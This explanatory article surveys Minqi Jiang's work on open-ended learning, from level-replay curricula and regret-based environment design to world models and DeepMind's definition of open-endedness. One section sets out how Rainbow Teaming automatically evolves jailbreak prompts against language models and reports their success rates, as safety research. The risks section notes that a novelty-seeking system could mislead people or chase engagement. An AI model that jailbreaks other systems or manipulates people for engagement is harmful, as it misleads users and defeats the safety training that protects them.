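# Minqi Jiang on open-ended learning as a path to general intelligence

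## 2020–2022: Choosing the environments in which agents train

Minqi Jiang is a machine-learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis at University College London while working at Meta's AI laboratory, FAIR. His advisers were Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette. He holds that an AI system becomes more general only if it keeps finding or generating new tasks and data to learn from, because it eventually learns all it can from any fixed dataset or simulator. Learning from a growing stream of tasks, with no fixed end point, is called open-ended learning. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) sets out this view in full. The view grew out of the narrower problem of choosing the mazes, race tracks and game levels on which a learning program should practise.

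### Reinforcement learning and its brittle agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over one attempt, or episode (later rewards usually count a little less). Nearly all training happens in simulators, since real-world trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

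An agent of this kind makes its own training data. If it never tries the left-hand corridor, it never learns what is down there. So it has to explore, trying actions that may earn less reward now in the hope of finding better ones. In Imbue's *Minqi Jiang, UCL*, a 2022 podcast interview, Jiang says that supervised learning, which fits a model to a ready-made set of examples with known answers, also depends on exploration. Somebody explored to collect those examples, he says, "but we just assume it's already solved."

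A level is one configuration of an environment, such as one maze layout. Agents that train on a small fixed set of levels tend to memorise them and then fail on slightly different ones. They also stop learning once they have mastered the set. Generating levels at random, which researchers call domain randomization, often helps but wastes a lot of practice. Blocks scattered at random over a grid seldom form anything like a maze, and many random levels are too easy or impossible. Jiang's early work is a series of attempts to build good autocurricula, which are sequences of training tasks that adjust to what the learner can currently do.

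### Prioritized Level Replay

In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) changed only which levels the agent replays, leaving the level generator as it was. Their method, PLR, requires little of the simulator beyond reloading a level from an identifier such as a random seed.

PLR gives each level a score after the agent has played it. Alongside its policy, the agent learns a value function V, which predicts the return still to come from any situation. After every step one can compare the prediction with events:

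δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. A positive δ means that things went better than predicted. For each step of the episode PLR adds up the errors from that point on, with shrinking weights, and takes the absolute value so that good and bad surprises do not cancel. The level's score is the average over all T steps:

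S = (1/T) Σₜ |δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …|

The setting λ controls how fast the weights shrink. Large prediction errors should pick out useful levels because they come from levels the agent solves some of the time, where practice ought to help. Errors are small on levels the agent has mastered or has no hope of solving, because it correctly predicts success or failure.

PLR then converts the scores into probabilities by ranking the levels and giving the level at rank k a weight of (1/k) raised to the power 1/β. In the main tests β was 0.1, so the second-ranked level's weight was (1/2)¹⁰, about a thousandth of the top level's. Almost all the score-based probability therefore goes to the top level until a new attempt changes its score.

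Old scores are a problem, though, because they describe an agent that has since changed. PLR corrects for this with a staleness term, which favours levels in proportion to the number of episodes since the agent last played them:

P(level) = (1 − ρ) × P(from score) + ρ × P(from staleness)

The method first decides whether to replay a level or draw an unseen one. When the training set is finite, the probability of a replay equals the share of levels already seen, so an agent that has seen 150 of 200 levels replays one 75% of the time. With ρ at 0.1, the method chooses the level by staleness alone in one replay out of ten. In those replays, a level last played 300 episodes ago is three times as likely to be chosen as one last played 100 episodes ago.

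The main test used Procgen, OpenAI's suite of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and were then tested on unseen levels. PLR raised the average test return to 128% of what the same agent achieved with uniformly drawn levels. UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the agent's input images during training, reached 130% by itself and 176% when combined with PLR. The gain from PLR varied widely between games. The return rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but stayed at 5.5 in Maze, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. It disappeared when PLR used only scores or only staleness.

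A smaller experiment tested whether PLR produces a curriculum. In grid mazes of known difficulty, PLR sampled harder levels as training went on, although it had no access to the difficulty labels. On the hardest of these environments, an agent restricted to 6,000 levels outperformed one that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly four billion. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses PLR's method of sampling levels by score plus staleness.

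### The environment as an opponent

PLR worked, but the argument for why it worked was only heuristic. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), which Jiang did not co-author, offered a firmer theory. In unsupervised environment design (UED), a developer supplies an environment with open parameters, such as the positions of the walls and the goal. A teacher process sets these parameters, and a student agent learns to solve the resulting levels. Jiang told Imbue that OpenAI's Procgen paper had prompted a similar thought: "what if we just thought about the environment as your opponent?"

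An adversarial teacher rewarded whenever the student does badly will wall off the goal so that the student always fails. Dennis and colleagues instead rewarded the teacher for regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the student's return. On an impossible level both returns are zero, so the teacher gets no reward.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a student can either head straight for the goal or follow the walls, and the teacher can offer three levels. Each cell gives the return, followed by the regret.

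| | Open room | Maze | Sealed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Head straight | 10, regret 0 | 2, regret 8 | 0, regret 0 |
| Follow walls | 6, regret 4 | 5, regret 5 | 0, regret 0 |

If levels are chosen at random, heading straight is the better policy, with an average return of 4 against about 3.7 for following walls. A teacher that minimizes returns picks the level with the sealed goal, where both policies score zero and the student learns nothing. A teacher that maximizes regret picks the maze when the student heads straight, because regret there is 8. The student does better in the maze by following walls, so it switches. Regret is then 5 in the maze and only 4 in the open room, so the teacher keeps choosing the maze. Neither side can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The student's worst-case regret has dropped from 8 to 5, and no mixture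 of the two policies would lower it further.

This holds in general. The best possible return on a level does not depend on the student, so a student that raises its return lowers its regret by the same amount, and the game between teacher and student is zero-sum. If the regret at equilibrium is v, no level gives the student a regret above v, because the teacher would otherwise switch to that level. Any other student policy would have an average regret of at least v on the levels the teacher is using, because the student would otherwise switch to that policy, so its worst-case regret would also be at least v. The equilibrium student therefore has the smallest possible worst-case regret, a property known as minimax regret.

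In practice, nobody knows the best possible return on a new level. PAIRED, an algorithm by Dennis and colleagues, therefore trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' returns to estimate how far the student falls short of the best. In their 2020 tests, PAIRED students solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%, while students trained on random levels never solved either. PAIRED's guarantee covers only the equilibrium, and nothing ensures that training reaches it. Jiang's group later pointed out that the comparison was also flawed, because PAIRED's teacher could place up to 50 blocks and the random baseline only 25. When both could place 50, random levels produced better students.

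### Training on less data

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) combined the two lines of work in a scheme called dual curriculum design. One teacher, the generator, produces levels, and another, the curator, chooses which ones to replay. PAIRED is then a generator without a curator, and PLR is a curator attached to a generator that produces levels at random. On this account, PLR was already designing environments by discarding most of the randomly generated levels.

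The theory also revealed a flaw in PLR. The original version trained the student on every level it played, including new random ones, which push it back towards whatever does well on an average random level. In the table's example, suppose the regret-seeking teacher supplies a share p of the training levels and the rest are random. Heading straight then earns 4 − 2p on average, and following walls earns about 3.67 + 1.33p. When p is below 0.1, the student goes back to heading straight, and its worst-case regret returns to 8. Jiang and colleagues proved more generally that, at equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret exceeds the best achievable by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns.

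The fix is to have the agent play new levels only so that the curator can score them, and to update the policy only on replays. This means learning from less data, which Jiang and his coauthors called counterintuitive. They also replaced the old score with closer estimates of regret, one of which compares the agent's best return so far on a level with the return it now predicts. In 2021 they tested the revised method, robust PLR, in a car-racing simulator on copies of 20 Formula One circuits that the agents had never driven. It clearly beat the original PLR with half as many policy updates. In mazes, robust PLR solved about 60% of test attempts, against 50% for PLR and 20% for PAIRED, but its lead over PLR became statistically significant only once both had made the same number of updates.

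Surprisingly, random search with a good filter could beat a trained teacher. This may reflect the difficulty of training PAIRED's teacher more than a weakness of learned teachers in general. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED perform comparably to the replay methods, partly by adding bonuses for more varied behaviour.

### Editing levels instead of drawing them

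Random search is less likely to find useful levels when an environment has more parameters, and the problem gets worse as the student improves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, a method that builds on levels that have already proved useful. ACCEL can start from an empty room. After the student trains on a replayed high-regret level, ACCEL makes a few small random edits to that level, adding or removing a block or moving the goal. The student plays the edited version without learning from it, and the version enters the pool only if its estimated regret is high. Repeated many times, this process turns empty rooms into mazes, even though ACCEL has no rule that favors mazes.

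ACCEL relies on the explicit assumption that a small edit to a level changes regret only a little, so levels similar to a useful one are often useful too. This seems to have held in the mazes. On generated mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than any in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR's 25%, while the other methods failed. ACCEL also did much better than its rivals with a simulated two-legged walker, but it succeeded in only 12% of attempts on the most extreme terrain.

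### What a fixed simulator leaves out

Choosing levels by regret can also teach an agent the wrong odds. Jiang's thesis collecting this work, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), describes a game in which the agent must eat either an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana gives 10 when it is correct. Always eating the banana is best, with an average reward of 3, against 2.1 for the apple. But a curriculum based on regret keeps changing how often each fruit is correct to increase the agent's regret, and after 200 million steps the agent had still not settled on the banana. In 2022, Jiang and his co-authors proposed a remedy that lets the curriculum choose the hard levels but computes rewards as if the hidden facts followed their true odds.

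That fix needs a simulator and knowledge of the true odds, and a curriculum can include only what its simulator can produce. Jiang wrote in the thesis that an agent in these mazes will stop learning once it has mastered their limited set of challenges. The 2022 position paper counts even NetHack, a game that can generate a different dungeon for every play, as a static environment, because its designers fixed in advance what can vary. A more realistic simulator can also be hard to build. The 2020 PLR paper had already noted that a completely realistic simulation of driving would require solving the driving problem first. Jiang proposed widening the search from levels to all kinds of training data, which he called generalized exploration.

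## 2022–2023: The argument that general intelligence needs open-ended exploration

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette made the case for generalized exploration in a position paper, which they posted in November 2022 and published in *Royal Society Open Science* in June 2023. The paper contains no experiments. They define general intelligence as something that keeps growing, argue that no fixed source of data can sustain that growth, and conclude that it requires an endless search for new data. In 2023 Jiang also wrote a shorter version alone, *Software²*, for the online magazine The Gradient.

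### Generality as a comparison

Definitions of general intelligence tend to refer to all possible tasks, a set that nobody can list. Jiang and his coauthors instead compare two models on a given set of tasks. Model A is more general than model B if A reaches a pass mark on more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every task that B passes. Here are two models with invented scores and a pass mark of 60:

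| | Translate | Summarize | Book a flight | Fix code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 65 | 20 |
| Model B | 80 | 65 | 30 | 40 |

A passes three tasks and B passes two. A also matches B at translating and beats it at summarizing, so A is more general. B's lead at fixing code does not count, because neither model passes that task. But if A had scored 79 at translating, neither model would be more general than the other, even though A would still pass more tasks.

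The definition therefore leaves many pairs of models unranked. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some domains, such as zero-sum games, may have no single most general agent. In rock-paper-scissors, each fixed choice beats one opponent and loses to another. Jiang's essay uses a stricter test, in which A must beat B on at least one task and match it on all the others. By that test, A is not more general than B because it is worse at fixing code.

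An increasingly general intelligence (IGI) is a system that keeps becoming more general relative to other systems and to its own past versions. The position paper equates general intelligence with an IGI. Unless the context shows otherwise, generality is judged on tasks that people do, would do or would benefit from. Under the pass-mark definition, every gain in generality means passing at least one more task. A model could become more general at most four times on a list of four tasks, so an IGI needs an endless list.

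Jiang and his coauthors add that an IGI will eventually overtake any system that is not an IGI. This does not follow from the definition alone, because the IGI must also eventually learn everything the other system can do. For example, if the tasks are numbered and an IGI learns tasks 2, 4, 6 and so on without end, it never becomes more general than a frozen model that can do only task 1.

### Why a fixed source runs out

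The position paper's running example is a virtual assistant that chats with its user and operates websites. A fixed collection of conversations limits the assistant because the collection can't cover the infinitely many facts about the world and goes out of date as products, events and language change.

Reinforcement learning has this problem too, even though the agent gathers its own data, because it gathers them inside a simulator. Researchers often encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, but this changes only how often, and in what order, it has the experiences the simulator allows. An assistant that practised on simulated web pages would still struggle with page designs missing from the simulation. Jiang and his coauthors thought the problem might even be worse for reinforcement learning than for supervised learning. The error of supervised models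 falls predictably as their data grow, and in 2022 the coauthors knew of no similar result for reinforcement-learning agents on new tasks.

They then argue that an agent that remembers its past solutions and keeps finding new challenges will develop a broad range of abilities, which should eventually exceed those of any agent that explores less effectively. Since an agent that explores less cannot be expected to learn more, they conclude that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if facilitated by open-ended exploration".

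The "only if" half is partly true by definition. If general intelligence means improvement without end, then a system that has stopped improving does not have it, however capable it is. Jiang's essay in The Gradient defines open-ended exploration as the way an IGI collects its training data, so a system without it "cannot, by definition, be an IGI". The argument therefore leaves open whether a frozen model could do every job that people do today. Many people would call such a model generally intelligent.

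The argument also makes the factual claim that fixed sources run out. This is plainly true of a small set of mazes but less obvious for richer sources. In a footnote to the preprint, Jiang and colleagues observe that one could number all possible environments and combine them into a single universal one. An agent could explore that unchanging environment forever without running out of tasks. They keep the environments separate because this divides the problem into convenient parts. How much a source contains therefore matters more than whether it is fixed. For example, people can keep writing new programs in a programming language whose rules stay the same.

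The "if" half also requires that the agent can learn from what it finds without forgetting what it learned before. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new ones, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Jiang and his coauthors set this aside as a separate challenge, although their argument depends on someone solving it. They also concede that neither open-endedness nor open-ended learning is enough. An agent could keep getting better at the game Minecraft and still be unable to drive a car. The tasks must also resemble things that people need done, so "if and only if" overstates their position.

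### The bootstrap problem

Jiang and his coauthors think that releasing the assistant and retraining it on whatever it encounters will probably fail to solve the problem of stale data. In their example, an assistant finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits the site more often. Its developers use the pages it visits to improve the simulated web where it trains. The assistant gets better at using Amazon, earns more reward there, and eventually stops visiting other shops, even if their prices are much lower.

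Retraining does not correct the mistake. Suppose an item costs $20 on Amazon and $15 on average elsewhere, but a few unlucky visits have led the assistant to expect $25 elsewhere. It shops only on Amazon, where it correctly predicts $20, so it collects no new data that would correct its $25 estimate for the other shops.

Jiang and his coauthors describe such traps with a formula from research on performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later meet:

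θ* = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)} [L(Z, θ)]

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and θ* for the values at which it gets stuck. D(θ*) is the distribution of data that the stuck model brings about, Z is one item from it, and L is the model's error on that item. θ* already gives the lowest average error on the data it generates, so retraining on those data returns the same parameters.

Earlier researchers studied whether retraining converges to such fixed points and how good those points are. Jiang and his coauthors want a general learner to avoid them. Occasionally visiting another shop at random could break the assistant's reliance on Amazon. But if the assistant trains only in a fixed simulation, it will at most learn the best strategy available there and then have nothing left to learn, which is another fixed point.

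### Collecting data and choosing among it

Their proposal has two loops. The outer loop, active collection, gathers or generates the new data from which the current model would learn most. The inner loop, prioritized training, selects what to practise from the existing data. If the assistant is bad at song lyrics, active collection could mean writing a program to fetch more lyrics from the web, and prioritized training would mean training most often on the songs it gets wrong.

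Most existing methods belong to the inner loop, including active learning, in which a program chooses items from a given pool for people to label. UED does some active collection because it generates new levels, but only within one simulator's settings.

Developers can collect data offline, through a separate process, or online, from the model's own use. Offline collection relies heavily on human effort and can reflect human biases, while online collection can reinforce the model's existing habits. Collecting data that targets the model's weaknesses should reduce both problems. After releasing the assistant, its developers would save the conversations that went badly and gather expert demonstrations on the websites where it fails. When the assistant was very unsure, a person could take over, and the developers would record their actions. They would then train a generative model on these records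 to produce similar examples, retrain the assistant on the enlarged collection, and repeat the process.

### Scoring a new task

To define the search precisely, Jiang and colleagues treat every task as a program that specifies the situations an agent can face, the actions it can take, their consequences and the rewards. A labelled dataset also fits this description, with each episode ending after one action. The situation might be a photograph, the action is the label the model gives it, and the reward is higher when the error is smaller. The same search can therefore cover both supervised and reinforcement learning.

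The search's first criterion is learning potential, written C(m, π) for a task m and the agent's current policy π. A task scores well if the agent has room to improve on it, can improve efficiently, and will not learn something that conflicts with its other tasks. Jiang's essay gives sums in different number bases as an example of such a conflict. The answer to 2 + 2 is 4 in base ten and 11 in base three, so a model that sees both without being told the base cannot learn a consistent rule.

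Learning potential is not enough, however. A search through all programs would turn up mostly broken ones, and many of the working ones would have nothing to do with any useful task. It might also get stuck in one small region. Jiang and his coauthors therefore add two terms:

m* = argmax_m [C(m, π) + α_D Σᵢ Δ_D(m, mᵢ) − Σₖ αₖ Δ_G(m, mₖ)]

The first sum is a bonus for being different from the tasks mᵢ, the best ones found so far. The second sum provides the grounding. It is a penalty for being far from the seed tasks mₖ, which are examples of what people want done. Δ_D and Δ_G are two measures of distance between tasks, and the α's are positive weights.

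Suppose that the search has already found one task, booking a flight, and that the designers have supplied one seed task, paying a bill online. With a diversity weight of 0.5 and a grounding weight of 1, three candidates might score as follows:

| Candidate task | Learning potential | Diversity bonus | Grounding penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a flight | 8 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 6.5 |
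| File an insurance claim | 7 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 8 |
| Sort meaningless symbols | 9 | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 3.5 |

When the search combines learning potential, the diversity bonus and the grounding penalty, it picks the insurance claim. The symbol puzzle has the highest learning potential, and the diversity bonus widens its lead because it is unlike anything found so far, but the grounding penalty puts it last. Without the diversity bonus, the search would pick cancelling a flight, which is almost the same as the task already found. Once the assistant has learned to file claims, that task's learning potential falls and the search moves on to another task.

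The result depends heavily on the weights. If the designers cut the grounding weight below about 0.44, the symbol puzzle ranks first again. A lower weight might be the right choice, since a strange task can prepare an agent for a useful one, and strong grounding would rule out the strange task. Jiang and his coauthors call the right amount of grounding an open question, and they write of the whole criterion that "we do not offer a specific solution". Nobody had a general way to measure the distance between tasks, or to estimate learning potential with little computation when every round of training changes it.

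There was also no accepted measure of success. Jiang and his coauthors describe a process that trains an agent on an endless supply of different mazes while steadily enlarging its memory. This process could score well on existing measures of novelty even though the agent remains limited to mazes. Without a better measure, it is hard to distinguish an IGI from a system that will plateau but has not done so yet.

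### Software that finds its own data

Jiang's essay applies the argument to generative models, which were improving quickly in 2023. Its title, "Software²", builds on "Software 2.0", Andrej Karpathy's name for programs that people create by specifying a goal and training a neural network on examples. In Software², people specify an exploration goal instead, and the system looks for its own tasks and data.

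A generative model can be both the learner and the source of new data. In The Gradient, Jiang pointed to language models that had improved by training on their own outputs after a filter removed the poor ones. Toolformer, for example, learned to use software tools this way. Another system searched for inputs that made a language model produce offensive text, and Jiang suggested using such inputs to correct the model as it trained. These examples all depend on a quality test to select useful data. A model that retrained on everything it wrote would be vulnerable to the bootstrap problem.

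The essay's main example is again an assistant that controls a web browser. It would train largely in a simulated web, which its developers would keep updating with pages the assistant visits and others they consider important. The search would favour websites from which the assistant could still learn, and it might also look for demonstrations on YouTube. In 2022 Jiang had complained to Imbue that much research on learned simulators only copies a simulator that already exists. A simulator learned from the live web would avoid that objection. The supply of tasks would keep growing, though much of the novelty would still come from people, who keep building websites and inventing things to do on them.

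Jiang cited a projection that training datasets could outgrow the supply of new high-quality data on the web as early as 2025. He expected considerable research effort to shift over the next several years from designing models to designing exploration goals and generating data. He was also optimistic that widely useful IGIs like the web assistant would appear soon. The forecast about research effort is easier to check than the one about IGIs, because there is no measure of open-ended learning.

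### Earlier routes to general intelligence

Jiang and his coauthors credit Jürgen Schmidhuber and Jeff Clune with proposing systems that set their own challenges, and Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman with showing that open-ended search has practical value. Jiang and his coauthors aimed to explain how such systems could work with modern machine learning.

They contrast their approach with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly general agent. AIXI is the agent that would score highest on a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter:

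Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ(π)

V_μ(π) is the expected return of policy π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, and an environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. Jiang and his coauthors object that no general procedure can compute K, and that weighting environments by simplicity is a subjective choice. They prefer to build up generality from the tasks a particular agent can learn next.

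Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is closer to their view. It searches for changes to its own program and adopts one when it can prove that the new program is better, but searching for proofs takes an enormous amount of computation. His later POWERPLAY looks for both a task that the current program cannot solve and a simple change that makes the program more general. Jiang and his coauthors think this also takes too much computation, and argue that estimating what the current model is ready to learn would reduce it.

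The comparison somewhat favours their own proposal, because POWERPLAY is an algorithm and theirs is a goal without a working method. Nobody can find the best task among infinitely many programs either, and some of those programs never finish running. They hope to use large generative models, which have already learned from human data what a sensible program or task looks like and could suggest plausible candidates.

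Clune's AI-generating algorithms would produce problems and agents that evolve together and become more complex. Jiang and his coauthors share his interest in open-ended processes but point out that such a system might produce a large population of specialists. They want a single agent that keeps its skills and becomes more general.

### Steering the search and its risks

Jiang and his coauthors present continual data collection partly as a way to keep models aligned with human preferences and values, which differ between people and change over time. A model trained once on fixed data cannot follow those changes. The search criterion also gives people some control, because they can replace the seed tasks or adjust the weight on each one. In his essay, Jiang likewise expects human guidance to be crucial in keeping these systems focused on the tasks people want done.

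The preprint's discussion of safe data collection covers only bias. Choosing the most instructive examples changes how often each kind of case appears in the training data, so the model can learn the wrong odds, as the fruit-eating agent did. Corrections existed for some settings, but Jiang and colleagues did not know how such errors would combine when a system collected data for many tasks at once.

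The journal version adds a paragraph on the risks of releasing an IGI. Jiang and colleagues warn that a system seeking novelty might show people inappropriate or misleading material because their reactions would be new data. They also warn that malicious users might steer its learning, for instance towards spreading misinformation, and that such effects could threaten the stability of society at a large scale.

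Grounding would not necessarily prevent this, because it measures how closely a task resembles the seed tasks, and misleading a customer can look very much like helping one. The worked example has a related weakness because one of its proposed signs of good performance is people's engagement with the assistant's content. An assistant retrained to fix low engagement could learn to hold people's attention without becoming more useful to them.

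## 2023–2024: World models, language models and Google DeepMind's programme

PLR and its successors judge a level by the returns an agent earns on it, so someone has to specify the task before training starts. A general agent would also need to prepare for tasks that nobody has specified yet. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) adapts the choice of training environments to this case. The agent first learns, without any reward, how its environment behaves, then gets its tasks.

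### Choosing environments for a world model

In the first phase, the agent learns a world model, a simulator built from its own experience. An encoder compresses everything the agent has seen and done into a short list of numbers. A predictor takes those numbers and an action and estimates what comes next. When the agent is given a task, it practises inside the model and collects no more real data.

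A world model can be accurate in easy environments but badly wrong in hard ones. Rigter and colleagues therefore wanted the model with the smallest worst-case regret across all environments and possible rewards. Nobody can compute that regret directly, but the model's prediction error limits how large it can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misjudges any policy's return by at most 3 points. If the best policy earns 50 in reality, it scores at least 47 in the model. The agent picks the policy that scores highest in the model, so its choice also scores at least 47 there and earns at least 44 in reality. Its regret is therefore at most 6, twice the model's maximum error.

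The general version is

regret ≤ [4γ / (1 − γ)²] × E

Here γ is again the discount, and E is the model's average prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1, along the route of an explorer that heads for wherever the model is most wrong. Rewards do not appear on the right-hand side, so a smaller error helps with all future tasks. But the bound is very loose. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100, while the multiplier on E is 39,600, so the bound is informative only if E is below about 0.0025. It gives a reason to work on the largest errors first but guarantees little about any real agent.

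The resulting algorithm, WAKER, trains several predictors side by side and uses their disagreement to estimate the error, since measuring it directly would require knowing the true behaviour of the environment. One time in five it picks an environment at random, and otherwise it favours those where the predictors disagree most. The explorer collects an episode there, and the world model trains on all the data so far. WAKER then uses imagined episodes to update the explorer and the error estimates. Randomness in an environment should not keep attracting the agent, because predictors that have all learned the odds of a coin toss agree with one another.

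The tests used simulated robots on rough terrain and rooms of coloured blocks to sort or push. After six days of training, Rigter and colleagues derived a policy for each task from the world model, ran it in 100 random environments and averaged the ten worst scores. The scales differ between tasks:

| Task | WAKER | Random environments | Hardest environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
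| Sort blocks with a car | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Walk on two legs | 818 | 749 | 543 |
| Keep a one-legged robot standing | 640 | 662 | 507 |

WAKER beat random sampling on almost all the tasks. Training only in the hardest environment usually did much worse than either, because a model trained in one difficult room may be wrong about all the others. WAKER also outscored random sampling in rooms with one more block than any in training, averaging 0.53 against 0.33. But it needed an agent that could explore well. When the agent moved at random within each environment, scores for basic block sorting were close to zero with every method of choosing environments.

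A variant of WAKER favoured environments where the error was falling fastest. This is closer to what Jiang calls learning potential, since a large error that never shrinks may mean more data will not help. The variant also beat random sampling but did slightly worse than favouring environments with the largest error. That fits the theory, which is about the largest error. The ranking might change with a richer source of environments, some of which stay unpredictable however much data the agent collects.

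Jiang and Rigter discussed WAKER for almost three hours in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Can we build a generalist agent?* (2024). The podcast's description presents the method as a way for agents to learn many worlds before their usual goal-directed training. These worlds still came from hand-built simulators with two or three adjustable settings. WAKER chose environments without relying on a fixed reward, but it did not extend the range of environments. Jiang's complaint to Imbue that learned simulators often just copy existing ones therefore applies to WAKER too.

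### Searching for a language model's weak points

A language model can write new test cases as text, so the search no longer needs a simulator. Jiang's 2023 essay had suggested finding inputs that make a model misbehave and using them to correct the model. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues built a system that does this. Jiang was one of the paper's twelve authors, listed with a Meta affiliation.

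Rainbow Teaming looks for adversarial prompts, which are requests that get a model to answer harmfully despite its safety training. It keeps one prompt in each cell of a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. In each round, the program draws a prompt from the grid and picks a different cell to improve, preferring cells whose prompts are weak. One language model, the mutator, rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. If the rewrite differs enough from the original, the target model answers it. Another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the target's answer to the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

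The judge compares answers rather than scoring them because prompts that reached a fixed maximum score could no longer be ranked against each other. When Samvelyan and colleagues had the program write each prompt from scratch instead of reusing old ones, it found fewer successful attacks, which suggests that an attack developed for one risk is often a useful starting point for another.

The design implements, for one narrow purpose, the search criterion that Jiang and his coauthors had proposed in 2022 without a method. The target's failures show where it has something to learn, the grid provides diversity, and the human-chosen categories provide grounding. Rejecting near-copies made the final prompts much more varied but lowered the share that worked from 99% to 92%.

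The 92% figure is for small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 after 2,000 rounds, with GPT-4 classifying answers as safe or unsafe. Against two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, 98% of the prompts succeeded. GPT-4's classifications matched those of human raters 81% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. These models are long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

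The retraining results are more relevant to Jiang's argument because they show that a search that adapts to the model can find failures that a fixed test set misses. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against the smallest Llama 2 chat model and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. On the 300 prompts from the other three runs, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, while scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded.

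Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of search and retraining to make the model more robust, but reported only one round of retraining. The search also used categories that people had fixed in advance. It could keep finding better prompts for each cell, but it could not add a kind of risk that its designers had overlooked.

### Open-endedness in the eye of an observer

By 2024 several of Jiang's collaborators were at Google DeepMind, including Michael Dennis, Jack Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel. Rocktäschel led its open-endedness team and had previously managed the reinforcement-learning team at FAIR in London, according to Imperial College London's *I-X Seminar*. The three wrote *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) with five colleagues. This position paper repeatedly cites Jiang's 2022 paper.

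Jiang is not among its authors, and it is unconfirmed whether he ever worked at DeepMind. The world-model paper lists him at University College London, and Rainbow Teaming lists him at Meta. A reposted Google DeepMind job advert does use Jiang's term "increasingly general intelligence", and describes open-ended co-evolution of agents and environments as critical to it.

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by what a system produces. The system turns out a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, game strategies or scientific papers, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

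Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Their informal example is a research student reading the papers of another laboratory. With invented numbers, the student's errors might look like this:

| | Predicting paper 4 | Predicting paper 5 | Predicting paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading 1 paper | 5 | 7 | 9 |
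| After reading 2 papers | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| After reading 3 papers | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The errors rise along each row, so later papers are more surprising to a student who stops reading, which is novelty. They also fall down each column, which shows learnability because reading more always helps. An open-ended laboratory would continue both patterns for ever.

The conditions exclude two kinds of meaningless variety. An observer watching random static on a television can learn the odds of each pixel, but after that, new images are no more surprising than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to new, unrelated patterns of static, each switch is surprising, but the earlier patterns do not help the observer predict the next one.

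Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse would find a series of aircraft designs novel but could never learn from it. An alien who knows far more about flight than people do would find the a series predictable. An engineering student might find it both novel and learnable. The observer's measure of error also determines which features count as interesting. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix that measure before knowing anything about the system, since otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and count its own inventions instead.

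Observers also have limited time, and Hughes and colleagues call DeepMind's agent AdA open-ended over a horizon of one month. AdA trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, and its developers chose tasks by learning potential, for which Hughes and colleagues cite Jiang's PLR. The agent kept gaining new abilities for about a month, and then its gains began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limits of both the task space and the agent's neural network. The result is some of the best evidence for Jiang's claim that a fixed simulator eventually runs out of new things for an agent to learn, although a larger network would also have delayed the plateau.

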